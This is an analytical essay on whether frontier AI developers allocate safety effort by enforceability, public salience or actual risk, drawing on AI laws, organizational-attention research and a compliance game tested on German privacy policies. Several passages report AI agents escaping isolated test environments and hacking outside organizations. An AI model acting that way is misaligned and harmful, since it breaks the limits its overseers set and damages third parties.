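# Do AI companies allocate safety effort by enforceability, salience or actual risk?

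## The three explanations and the duties AI companies face

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until August 2025, most of their safety commitments to the public were voluntary. Binding duties in the European Union took effect that month, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. Companies now have too many commitments and duties to give each one equal staff and money. The three main explanations of how they choose are that they put effort where a regulator could catch and punish them, where the public is looking, or where harm is most likely and severe.

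Two duties in California's SB 53 show why the choice matters. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check online whether that document exists. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the framework must also cover how the company secures unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector would need access to the company's networks and buildings to find out whether it guards the weights well, and might still miss a flaw that a thief would find.

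The EU's Code of Practice, a rulebook that developers may sign to show that they comply with EU law, gives an idea of how demanding good security is. Its text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to name the attackers their defences are meant to stop, including criminals and other non-state groups. The glossary describes an attack by such a group as the work of roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. Signatories then send the regulator a description of their defences, with any outside security reviews they have, but the description can be well written even if the defences are weak.

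### Terms and predictions

Safety effort means the staff, money, computing power, research, testing and management time that a company spends on preventing harm from its AI systems. Enforceability is how likely a regulator is to detect, prove and punish a breach of a duty. It helps to write the punishment side as a product:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × size of the fine

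In an example with invented numbers, a company faces a $1 million fine for either a missing document or poor security. The missing document is certain to be noticed and trivial to prove, so the fine has an expected cost of $1 million. If a regulator would notice poor security one time in ten and could then prove the violation half the time, the expected cost is $50,000. If proper security costs $20 million, the fine gives the company almost no reason to pay for it.

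Salience is how strongly an issue stands out to decision-makers, whatever its real probability. News coverage or a recent vivid event can make an issue salient. Actual risk is expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, as best anyone can estimate them. A 1% chance of a $10 billion harm has an expected harm of $100 million, twice that of a certain $50 million harm, although the certain harm is much easier to picture. EU law also defines risk in terms of probability and severity.

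If companies allocate safety effort by enforceability, they prioritize the duties with the highest expected penalties. They write the required documents, file the registrations and meet the deadlines, then give whatever effort is left to work that inspectors can't see. Effort should rise as an enforcement date approaches and change little after a news story that affects neither the law nor the chance of an inspection. This pattern is likely to produce symbolic compliance, meaning visible steps, such as policies and notices, that satisfy the form of a rule without achieving its purpose.

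If salience determines safety effort, effort rises after a vivid event and falls as coverage declines, even though neither the law nor the hazard has changed. This need not be cynical, because managers have limited time to notice and understand problems, and a front-page problem takes up some of that time whether or not it is probable. The increase should also be limited to the kind of harm in the news. After a scandal about chatbots and teenagers, a company would hire more people for child safety but would not expand the team that tests whether models help with biological weapons.

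If companies allocate safety effort by actual risk, effort follows expected harm even where nobody is looking. It holds steady when the headlines stop, and it changes when the evidence about a hazard changes, for example when a test finds that a model can do something dangerous. But a company that cared only about harm would spend where the next dollar removes the most expected harm, which may not be on the biggest risk. A huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce might sensibly get less money than a moderate one with a known fix. A mismatch between the size of a risk and the size of its budget is therefore weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems.

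The Code of Practice is meant to make companies allocate safety effort by actual risk. Its signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to risk management, and that these resources will be appropriate to the risks of their models. EU officials have to rely on enforceability to get that result.

### The duties as of December 2026

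The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two layers. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

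Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, while Meta has not. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more information requests to non-signatories. Signing therefore lowers the scrutiny a company can expect, so even a company that cares only about enforcement has a reason to sign.

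The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and to 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. Enforcement of those rules began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

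The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, including its source code, and order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model. A further regulation covers how the Office runs evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

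Staffing is the weak point in enforcement. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission's new team for policing AI companies has 38 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone, and they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. If all 38 officials worked only on those companies, there would be between two and eight for each. A team of that size can read what a company sends, but it is much less certain that it can find what the company leaves out.

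California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The state can fine a company for failing to publish, making false statements about risk, or not following its own framework (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025). The last of these penalties makes a company's own promises legally enforceable, which also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The bill exempts both from public-records requests, according to its official digest on CalMatters.

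New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law firm Davis Polk says that office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general. The amended law delays enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

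Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which makes it the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit and safety-framework duties both start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law's disclosure and whistleblower rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The audit requirement may be the most important provision for enforceability in any of the US laws, since an auditor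 can look at things that can't be seen in a published document, though much will depend on how thorough the auditors are.

Two sets of promises are older than all of these laws. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing models before release and investing in protecting unreleased weights. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose severe risks they could not keep below thresholds set in advance. Neither set provided for inspections or fines, though researchers have since scored companies on how well they kept their promises.

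| Duty or promise | Who can check | Maximum penalty | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office, through documents, model evaluations and complaints | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; older models 2 August 2027 | Wilson Sonsini; Future of Life Institute |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, mainly through company reports | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to the duties behind it | July 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
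| California SB 53 | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the public can read frameworks | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Goodwin; Data Privacy + Security Insider |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; Davis Polk; Morrison Foerster |
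| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General; independent auditors | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million after that | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Latham & Watkins; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| White House commitments | No official inspector; press and researchers | None of its own | July 2023 | Text of the commitments |
| Seoul commitments | No official inspector; press and researchers | None of its own | May 2024; frameworks due by February 2025 | Text of the commitments |

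The penalties differ greatly in size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins. The EU maximum is never below €15 million, and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion. A company that responded only to expected penalties would worry far more about EU law than about California law, unless it thought the chance of an EU fine was tiny.

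### Why the causes are hard to separate

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI said afterwards that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

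All three explanations fit that response. The hack was widely reported, and the AI Office gained its power to fine on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI announced the incident. The escape was also evidence that such failures were more likely than the company had assumed, so a developer that cared only about expected harm would have tightened its testing too.

Regulators also follow the news, which makes the causes harder to separate. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* observed that the requests came only weeks after a series of highly publicized security incidents.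 Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the Office had reportedly sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had broken into three outside organizations. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in November.

So coverage probably raised the chance of detection, at least for these companies and this type of failure. Evidence that companies improve after a regulator steps in would not show that enforcement caused the improvement, because the company and the regulator may both have been reacting to the same headlines. Enforcement also creates coverage, since a state's lawsuit against a famous company is news.

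News coverage affects even the estimates of risk. The Code of Practice requires signatories to look for serious incidents in media reports, social media posts and incident databases (public collections of reported AI harms, usually compiled from news stories). This is sensible, but it means that a company trying to follow actual risk still learns about part of that risk through the press.

The California case will show that even a voluntary safety promise carries some legal risk if the state's claim succeeds. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and it seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of a general law against unfair business practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had slipped out of its control over 80 times in tests, but made only 27 of those cases public, or roughly a third, Xinhua reported.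 OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

Enforceability is uncertain even to the people who have to enforce the rules. Lawyers quoted in Constantin argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Office could not fine anyone for an escape of this kind, even if it could prove the facts.

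The three explanations are easiest to tell apart where they predict different levels of effort. Strong security at a company that has never had a publicized theft would point to actual risk, because detection is unlikely, there is no coverage, and the possible harm is large. California can punish a company for a false confidential risk summary, but the public will never see the summaries, so careful work on them would be hard to explain by salience. Enforcement dates fixed long in advance also help. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 regardless of the news, so a rise in effort just before then, concentrated on what the auditors will examine, would point to enforceability. Salience can be tested by checking how much of the effort that follows a scandal remains a year or two later, once press coverage has faded.

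The training-data summary shows that a duty can be easy to check and still not be met. Anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, yet Euractiv reported in August 2026 that many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none. During the first year of that duty, the Commission had no power to fine anyone. This fits the enforceability explanation, in which detection matters only when a penalty follows, but it fits just as well if developers believe that a missing summary does little harm.

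Companies also have motives outside the three explanations, such as commercial interest. The theft of a model's weights would be a disaster for the public if the model could help build weapons, but it would also give a competitor the company's most valuable asset, so the company would guard the weights even if no law required it and no reporter was watching. Business customers may also pay for reliable models. Some founders and employees are motivated by a belief that AI could do catastrophic harm. That belief will often lead to the same spending as a careful estimate of actual risk, but it can also lead a company to focus on the dangers its founders happened to worry about first. Safety effort that no law requires and that gets no public attention is therefore clearer evidence against enforceability and salience than it is for actual risk.

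## What organizational research says about which problems firms notice

Fines, headlines and risk estimates can change what a company does only once somebody there notices them and spends time on them. Organizational attention is the time and effort a firm's decision-makers spend noticing, interpreting and acting on an issue. Researchers have studied it since the 1940s, when Herbert Simon argued that people can't consider every option or every consequence of their choices, so an organization has to direct its members' attention towards some matters and away from others. *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien's survey of this research, cites Simon's later point that attention becomes scarcer as information becomes more plentiful.

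### The attention-based view of the firm

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, built Simon's idea into a general account of why firms act as they do. It starts with individual managers, who can deal with only a few issues at a time. What they do therefore depends on which issues have their attention and which responses come to mind. Routine work takes less of their attention, but a hazard that the company has never dealt with requires them to concentrate.

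The issues managers attend to depend in turn on their situation. Ocasio's main evidence is a series of field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter lay on the ground. They also littered less after watching the researchers' accomplice drop litter in a clean place, though they would have littered more if they were simply copying others. Ocasio argues that the accomplice's act drew their attention to the rule against littering.

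Managers are more likely to discuss production problems when they hold a committee meeting at a factory than when they hold it at headquarters. The agenda, the length of the meeting and the papers on the table also affect which problems come up and how long managers spend on them.

The last part of the theory explains how people and issues end up in particular situations. A company has many channels, such as meetings, reports and budget requests, and Ocasio names four things that determine what goes into each:

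- **Rules**, written or unwritten, tell managers what counts as success. Microsoft's rule in the 1990s was to be the first company to exploit each big shift in computer technology, and Ocasio thinks this explains its fast response to Netscape, an early leader in internet software.
- **Positions** divide up the work, so a production manager and a sales manager watch different parts of the world.
- **Resources** matter because managers tend to favour solutions that use the staff and skills they already have.
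- **Players** are people with influence, including influence over decisions they don't formally take part in. A chief executive who doesn't sit on the board's pay committee may still sway what it decides.

A company can therefore treat the same issue differently in different settings. Its strategic plan may address long-term threats while its investment decisions depend on short-term cash flow. Ocasio wasn't writing about AI companies, but his reasoning suggests that all three explanations could hold inside one of them. The lawyers may prioritize duties by enforceability, the press office by salience, and the safety researchers by actual risk. The effort each duty gets would then depend on which group has the most influence over the budget.

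The theory is hard to refute. Ocasio conceded that it was at an early stage and that its mechanisms were abstract, but he saw it as an advantage that the theory can explain both why firms change and why they don't. Because it fits either outcome, it can't predict which will happen until somebody looks inside a particular firm, and few researchers have done so. Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles and found a strong focus on whole organizations rather than on the meetings and other settings where managers pay attention. They warn that this leaves other explanations open. For example, some researchers have linked diverse management teams to better performance, but a shift in a firm's attention could have caused both.

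### Directed and captured attention

Ocasio's later *Attention to Attention* (2011) uses a distinction from neuroscience between top-down attention, which is guided by people's existing ideas, and bottom-up attention, which is triggered by a stimulus. A security manager uses top-down attention when she checks access logs every week because she expects thieves, and bottom-up attention when she drops everything after reading that hackers have robbed a competitor. *Is that an opportunity?*, a paper on how top managers recognize opportunities, describes how striking features of the environment capture attention whether or not anyone expected them.

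Companies notice salient problems mainly through bottom-up attention. They notice legal requirements and actual risks more through top-down attention, because few people come across a filing deadline or a worrying test result unless the company has asked someone to look. But managers who are looking for one danger can miss another, and a vivid event may then lead them to correct their priorities. A company whose safety effort jumps after a scandal may be overreacting, or it may be catching up with a risk it should have seen earlier.

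Incentives direct attention too. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that paying someone more for one task draws attention away from their other tasks. They also report that people often concentrate their effort just before an evaluation and then slacken. They think limited attention explains this pattern just as well as rational calculation does. So a burst of work just before the Illinois audits begin in 2028 would show that the date mattered, but not whether managers had weighed the expected fine or simply seen a deadline coming.

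Researchers still know little about how firms cope with many demands at once. In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024) ask how organizations divide attention among conflicting goals, and whether there is a point at which adding goals makes a firm less effective. An AI company with duties in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield faces this problem. The researchers also ask how attention works in flatter organizations and online platforms, and whether generative AI will make it easier or harder for managers to focus. They call for better ways to measure attention and for evidence that it changes how firms behave.

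Mack, Cho and Yi studied US banks from 2002 to 2010, using transcripts of investor calls, the banks' accounts and loan data. Banks whose top managers paid focused, consistent attention were better at responding to the housing crisis by breaking with past practice and cutting their exposure to property loans. The finding suggests that steady attention helps a firm deal with a real hazard, although well-run banks may simply have been better at both staying focused and responding to the crisis.

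### Eight environmental events

The most direct evidence on what makes an industry notice a problem comes from *Not All Events Are Attended Equally* (Hoffman and Ocasio, 2001), which examines why the US chemical industry took some environmental events seriously and ignored others. Hoffman and Ocasio matched four famous events with comparable ones: two oil spills, two books, two Earth Days and two cases of industrial pollution. They measured the industry's attention by counting articles about each event in Chemical Week, a trade magazine, and did the same with the New York Times for the general public and the Wall Street Journal for the financial world. They also read the articles to see whom outsiders blamed and whether people in the industry worried about its image.

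| Event | Chemical Week | New York Times | Wall Street Journal | Did outsiders hold the chemical industry accountable? | Did insiders examine its image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, book on pesticides (1962) | 10 | 21 | 4 | High | High |
| *The Limits to Growth*, book on economic growth (1972) | 1 | 14 | 3 | Low | Moderate |
| Cuyahoga River fire (1969) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
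| Love Canal toxic waste (1978) | 10 | 35 | 0 | High | High |
| First Earth Day (1970) | 3 | 31 | 5 | Moderate | Low |
| Earth Day anniversary (1990) | 6 | 33 | 2 | Moderate, and favourable | High |
| Burmah Agate oil spill (1979) | 0 | 31 | 0 | None | None |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill (1989) | 2 | 124 | 108 | Low | Moderate |

Accidents of similar physical size can get very different amounts of attention. Two tankers each spilled about 10.7 million gallons of oil, the Burmah Agate off Texas after a freighter rammed it and the Exxon Valdez in Alaska after running aground. In the year after each spill, the Times ran 31 articles on the Burmah Agate and 124 on the Exxon Valdez. In the first month, however, it ran 15 on the Burmah Agate and only 7 on the Exxon Valdez.

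Hoffman and Ocasio matched the Exxon Valdez and Burmah Agate spills by volume of oil and didn't estimate the damage, so the comparison can't show that newspaper attention had nothing to do with expected harm. Volume is a poor measure of harm. The Exxon Valdez oil coated about 1,200 miles of shoreline, while the Burmah Agate and its leaking cargo burned for five days and much of the oil came ashore around Galveston.

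The industry did not pay most attention to the events that newspapers covered most, contrary to what a simple salience account would predict. The Times and the Journal together ran more than six times as many articles on the Exxon Valdez as on Love Canal, yet Chemical Week ran 2 on the Exxon Valdez and 10 on Love Canal. Hoffman and Ocasio concluded that the amount of outside coverage did little to explain the industry's attention. Their counts don't rule out some link. Ranking the eight events by coverage gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the Times and Chemical Week, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With so few events, chance could easily produce that figure or hide a real effect. Statistical studies of press coverage are better suited to measuring an effect because they use far more firms.

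#### Blame and image

Blame explained the pattern better than the amount of coverage did. In June 1969, oily waste on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland burned for 24 minutes and damaged two railway bridges. The fire later became a symbol of the environmental movement, but neither national newspaper covered it at the time. The local paper, the Plain Dealer, treated it as an embarrassment for the city and named no company, and Chemical Week did not cover it.

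The culprit at Love Canal was known from the start. The Hooker chemical company had buried 21,800 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, and people later built a neighbourhood on and around the site. When New York's health department declared a health hazard there in August 1978, reports blamed Hooker and raised questions about how every chemical company had disposed of its waste. Chemical Week covered the story within a week or so and later started a monthly section on waste disposal.

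Chemical Week paid attention in all four cases where outsiders held the chemical industry accountable, though for the 1990 Earth Day the industry was getting credit for its efforts as well as criticism. The magazine also covered *The Limits to Growth* and the Exxon Valdez spill, which few people held against chemical companies but which made the industry worry about its image. *The Limits to Growth* criticized industrial growth in general, but Chemical Week asked whether it might be another *Silent Spring*, the book that had turned public opinion against pesticides. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the magazine wrote about chemicals for breaking up the oil, some of them made by an Exxon subsidiary. If they failed, the industry might look unable to clean up after an environmental disaster.

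Attention to an event lasted when outsiders challenged how the chemical industry saw itself and the industry argued back. Chemical makers thought of themselves as scientists improving people's lives. They could dismiss the students protesting on the first Earth Day as political activists, and *Chemical Week* judged the day good for industry on balance. Rachel Carson, who wrote *Silent Spring*, was a marine biologist, and the scientists who shared her concerns were much harder to dismiss. Hoffman and Ocasio also suggest that an event gets more attention when it involves powerful people or organizations, when it affects the industry's core technology, and when the industry already accepts some responsibility for that kind of problem.

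#### How far the evidence goes

Blame could influence firms through salience or enforceability, and Love Canal doesn't show which. In the first week, New York's environmental commissioner promised to investigate how firms handled waste, and Hooker faced angry calls to help pay for the cleanup, by court order if necessary. A chemical executive in August 1978 therefore had reason to fear both embarrassment and a large bill. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which taxed chemical companies and made them responsible for cleaning up abandoned sites. Hoffman and Ocasio didn't measure expected penalties, so their results are compatible with either motive.

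A firm can also notice a problem without working to make its products safer. Much of Chemical Week's coverage defended the industry. An editorial on Love Canal said Hooker had no legal liability, and another article said a repeat elsewhere was unlikely. After *Silent Spring*, Monsanto published a parody of the book, and American Cyanamid made one of its top research scientists a spokesman for pesticides. Such work takes up managers' time without making any chemical safer. An AI company might likewise respond to criticism by hiring more lobbyists.

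The design has other weaknesses, some of which Hoffman and Ocasio acknowledge. They chose the eight events for contrast, so the sample isn't representative. They also developed their hypotheses from these events, so the same events can't be used to test them. A trade magazine reflects the interests of its readers and sources, and its articles are only a proxy for what happens inside companies.

The evidence on image is weaker than the evidence on blame. Hoffman and Ocasio found the blame in newspapers before Chemical Week took up the story, so the order of events supports their argument. But they judged the industry's concern about its image from Chemical Week, which they also used to measure attention. If managers worried about an event that the magazine ignored, the data would not show that worry. Hoffman and Ocasio accept that the decision to publish may have prompted the concern about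 image, although image was already a central theme in the first articles on *The Limits to Growth* and the Exxon Valdez.

### Predictions for an AI company

These studies cover other industries, so applying them to AI developers requires inference. They suggest looking at which team is responsible for an issue, which meeting it comes up in, and whom outsiders blame when something goes wrong.

A problem that no team owns has no regular route to a decision-maker. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment. The problem could belong to the security team, the researchers who built the test, or the people who trained the model. If the company hasn't assigned it to one of them, each may assume that another is dealing with it. A hazard that clearly belongs to one team should therefore get more effort than an equally dangerous one that could belong to any of three.

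Laws can make someone inside a company responsible for a problem. Whoever writes the internal-risk summaries that California requires may learn something about those risks. The oversight duty in the EU's Code of Practice should put risk on the agenda of a company's top managers. Both could raise safety effort even if managers never calculate the chance of a fine. The attention-based view therefore predicts that duties with a named person responsible, a document and a deadline will get more effort than their penalties alone would justify. That would look like a response to enforceability, but it would continue even if the fine were small, as long as the company kept the role and the deadline.

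The meeting where an issue is raised determines what it competes with. At a meeting about whether to release a model next week, a failed safety test is hard to ignore because it bears directly on the decision. A harm that builds up across several models, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, may not give anyone a reason to delay a particular release. In a budget meeting, work on that harm would compete with requests for more computing power, and someone would need to argue for it. A company could therefore respond well to dangers that show up in release tests and still neglect slower ones that are just as serious. Employees' accounts are one of the few ways to find out which meetings an issue reaches.

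The theory's clearest prediction concerns blame, because it differs from what the amount of press coverage alone would predict. When a criminal uses an AI-generated voice to trick someone into sending money, reporters may blame the criminal, the bank or the phone company. When a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, they are more likely to blame the company that made it. If Hoffman and Ocasio are right, AI developers will put more effort into preventing such deaths than into preventing fraud, even when both get the same coverage and fraud does more damage overall. A developer that allocated effort by actual risk would base it on the damage, regardless of whom the press blamed.

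A fair test would compare incidents with similar coverage and harm but different targets of blame. Because lawsuits tend to follow blame, it would also need to include cases where a company is blamed but faces little legal risk. If companies acted only when a lawsuit was likely, enforceability would be the better explanation.

The chemical study also suggests when one company's accident will change its competitors' behaviour. Love Canal worried the whole industry because most chemical makers had waste to dispose of and many probably had links to similar dumps. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, other developers had reason to pay attention if outsiders treated the escape as a problem with AI agents in general. If outsiders blamed careless management at OpenAI, competitors could more easily treat the escape as OpenAI's failure, even if their own test environments had the same flaws.

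## A model of unequal enforceability and its test on German privacy policies

A company that has noticed two duties still has to decide how much to spend on each. If it cares only about enforcement, it will compare the cost of meeting a duty with the expected penalty for ignoring it. Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968) is the standard economic treatment of such penalties. In it, a government can raise the chance of catching and convicting offenders by spending more on police and courts, and can also change the size and form of the punishment.

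A government can reach the same expected penalty with frequent small fines or rare large ones. A 50% chance of a $2 million fine and a 10% chance of a $10 million fine both have an expected cost of $1 million. Raising a fine is cheaper than hiring inspectors, which gives governments a reason to punish rarely and heavily, but legal maximums limit the size of the fine. In the earlier example of a company with a $20 million security bill and a 5% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $400 million for the spending to pay for itself, far above the maximum in any of the US state laws.

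European privacy law imposed one duty that is easy to check and one that is hard to check, and thousands of firms had to respond to both on the same day.

### Two duties and one inspector

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires firms to publish certain facts about how they use personal data, such as their legal basis for processing it and how long they keep it. Firms must present those facts in "clear and plain language". An official can easily check whether a privacy policy gives a storage period, but whether its language is plain is largely a matter of opinion, and neither the regulation nor the EU's highest court has settled how to judge it.

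Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, model compliance as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm's privacy policy is worth v to it, and meeting each of its two duties, disclosure and readability, costs k. The firm chooses which duties to meet at the same time as the regulator chooses which to inspect. An inspection detects missing disclosures with probability π_d and poor readability with a lower probability, π_r. If the regulator finds a breach, the firm ends up with nothing. Inspections are free, and the regulator never accuses a firm that has complied.

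A regulator that can inspect both duties will do so, since inspections are free, and the firm will then always meet at least the disclosure duty. If it also writes clearly, it keeps v − 2k for certain. If it doesn't, it saves k but keeps the remaining v − k only when the regulator misses the breach, which gives it (1 − π_r)(v − k) on average. Full compliance is the better choice when

k < π_r(v − k)

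The left side is the cost of writing clearly and the right side is the expected penalty for not doing so. Solving for k gives a threshold,

k_u = π_r v / (1 + π_r)

and the firm meets both duties whenever k is below it. The threshold doesn't contain π_d, so getting better at spotting missing disclosures would do nothing for readability.

Suppose v = 100, π_d = 0.9 and π_r = 0.6, so the threshold for k is 37.5. At k = 30, full compliance yields 40 and disclosure alone yields 28, so the firm meets both duties. At k = 40, full compliance yields 20 and disclosure alone yields 24, so the firm discloses everything but does not write clearly.

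A regulator short of money may be able to inspect only one duty, and it has to be unpredictable about which. If it always inspected disclosure, where inspections work best, firms would ignore readability completely, and the regulator would catch more breaches by switching to it. If it always inspected readability, firms would stop disclosing. In this example, the regulator inspects readability 60% of the time and disclosure 40% of the time. A firm with k = 30 then meets only one duty and chooses disclosure 60% of the time, so out of 100 such firms, about 60 would disclose everything but write unclearly, and 40 would write clearly but leave things out.

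The table gives the firm's average payoff from each choice.

| Firm's choice | Both duties inspected, k = 30 | Both duties inspected, k = 40 | One duty inspected, k = 30 | One duty inspected, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets neither duty | 4 | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Disclosure only | 28 | 24 | 44.8 | 38.4 |
| Readability only | 7 | 6 | 44.8 | 38.4 |
| Meets both duties | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

With the weaker regulator, the firm meets both duties only if k is below about 26.5.

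Giving the regulator more money can also make a firm write less clearly. At k = 40, a firm facing the weaker regulator writes clearly 40% of the time. If the regulator has enough money to inspect both duties, the firm always discloses but never writes clearly. *Regulatory capacity in a game of asymmetric regulation* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2025) reports, as a general result of a follow-up model, that extra capacity improves compliance with the duty that is easy to enforce but can reduce compliance with the other.

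Harm doesn't directly affect the firm's choice, because the firm doesn't bear the damage its breaches do to society. Ganglmair and colleagues also assume for simplicity that both breaches do the same damage. Harm could still affect the choice through the regulator. If an unreadable policy did twice as much damage as an incomplete one, a regulator with limited capacity would care more about catching it. When the calculation is repeated with that change, firms choose readability 57% of the time instead of 40%. So a firm that doesn't care about the public may still act as if it were allocating effort by actual risk, provided that the regulator allocates its own effort that way.

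### Work that nobody can measure

In the inspection game, meeting one duty doesn't make it harder to meet the other, but inside a company it often does, because the same people work on both. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this problem for an employer and a worker. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, a factory that pays workers per item but can't easily check quality may get more items but worse ones.

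In their mathematical model, the worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees an imperfect measure of performance on each and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measure. The worker then chooses the efforts that maximize

expected pay − cost of effort − ½ × r × variance of pay

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk. In the version that matters here, the cost of effort depends only on the total. An hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of another, so if the employer raises the rate for one task, the worker moves time to it from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a flat wage, even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it.

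This means that a heavy fine for a missing document could reduce safety. If the engineers who secure a model's weights also have to supply the facts for the company's filings, a stricter filing rule takes up time they would have spent on security. The inspection game leaves out this effect. In that model, a stricter check on disclosure never makes a firm write less clearly when the regulator inspects both duties.

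The analogy is imperfect because a company can hire more people, while a single worker has only so many hours. The problem should therefore be worst where specialists are scarce. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a partial remedy, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company could do this by giving filings to a separate compliance team, although that team would still need the engineers to explain their work.

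### What German firms changed

To test their model, Ganglmair and colleagues collected 585,329 privacy policies from 75,683 German firms, using the Internet Archive's snapshots of web pages. The policies date from early 2014 to mid-2021, and every firm had at least one from before the GDPR took effect and one from after.

They measured disclosure in two ways. A statistical model sorted the paragraphs into 50 topics, and they counted how many different topics each policy covered. They also counted words, giving more weight to topics that often appear in paragraphs with the information the GDPR requires. For readability they used two formulas. The German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard test of how hard a text is, is

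180 − average words per sentence − 58.5 × average syllables per word

Higher scores mean easier text, and anything below 50 counts as difficult. The average policy has 17.8 words per sentence and 2.16 syllables per word, which gives a score of about 36. The official German text of the GDPR scores below 9. The other formula, a Swedish index known as LIW, adds sentence length to the percentage of long words, so a lower score means easier text.

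Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that disclosure rose by about 50% when measured by topics and almost 80% when measured by weighted words. They read those percentages directly from a regression on logarithms, a common shortcut that understates large increases. Exact conversion gives roughly 60% and 115%.

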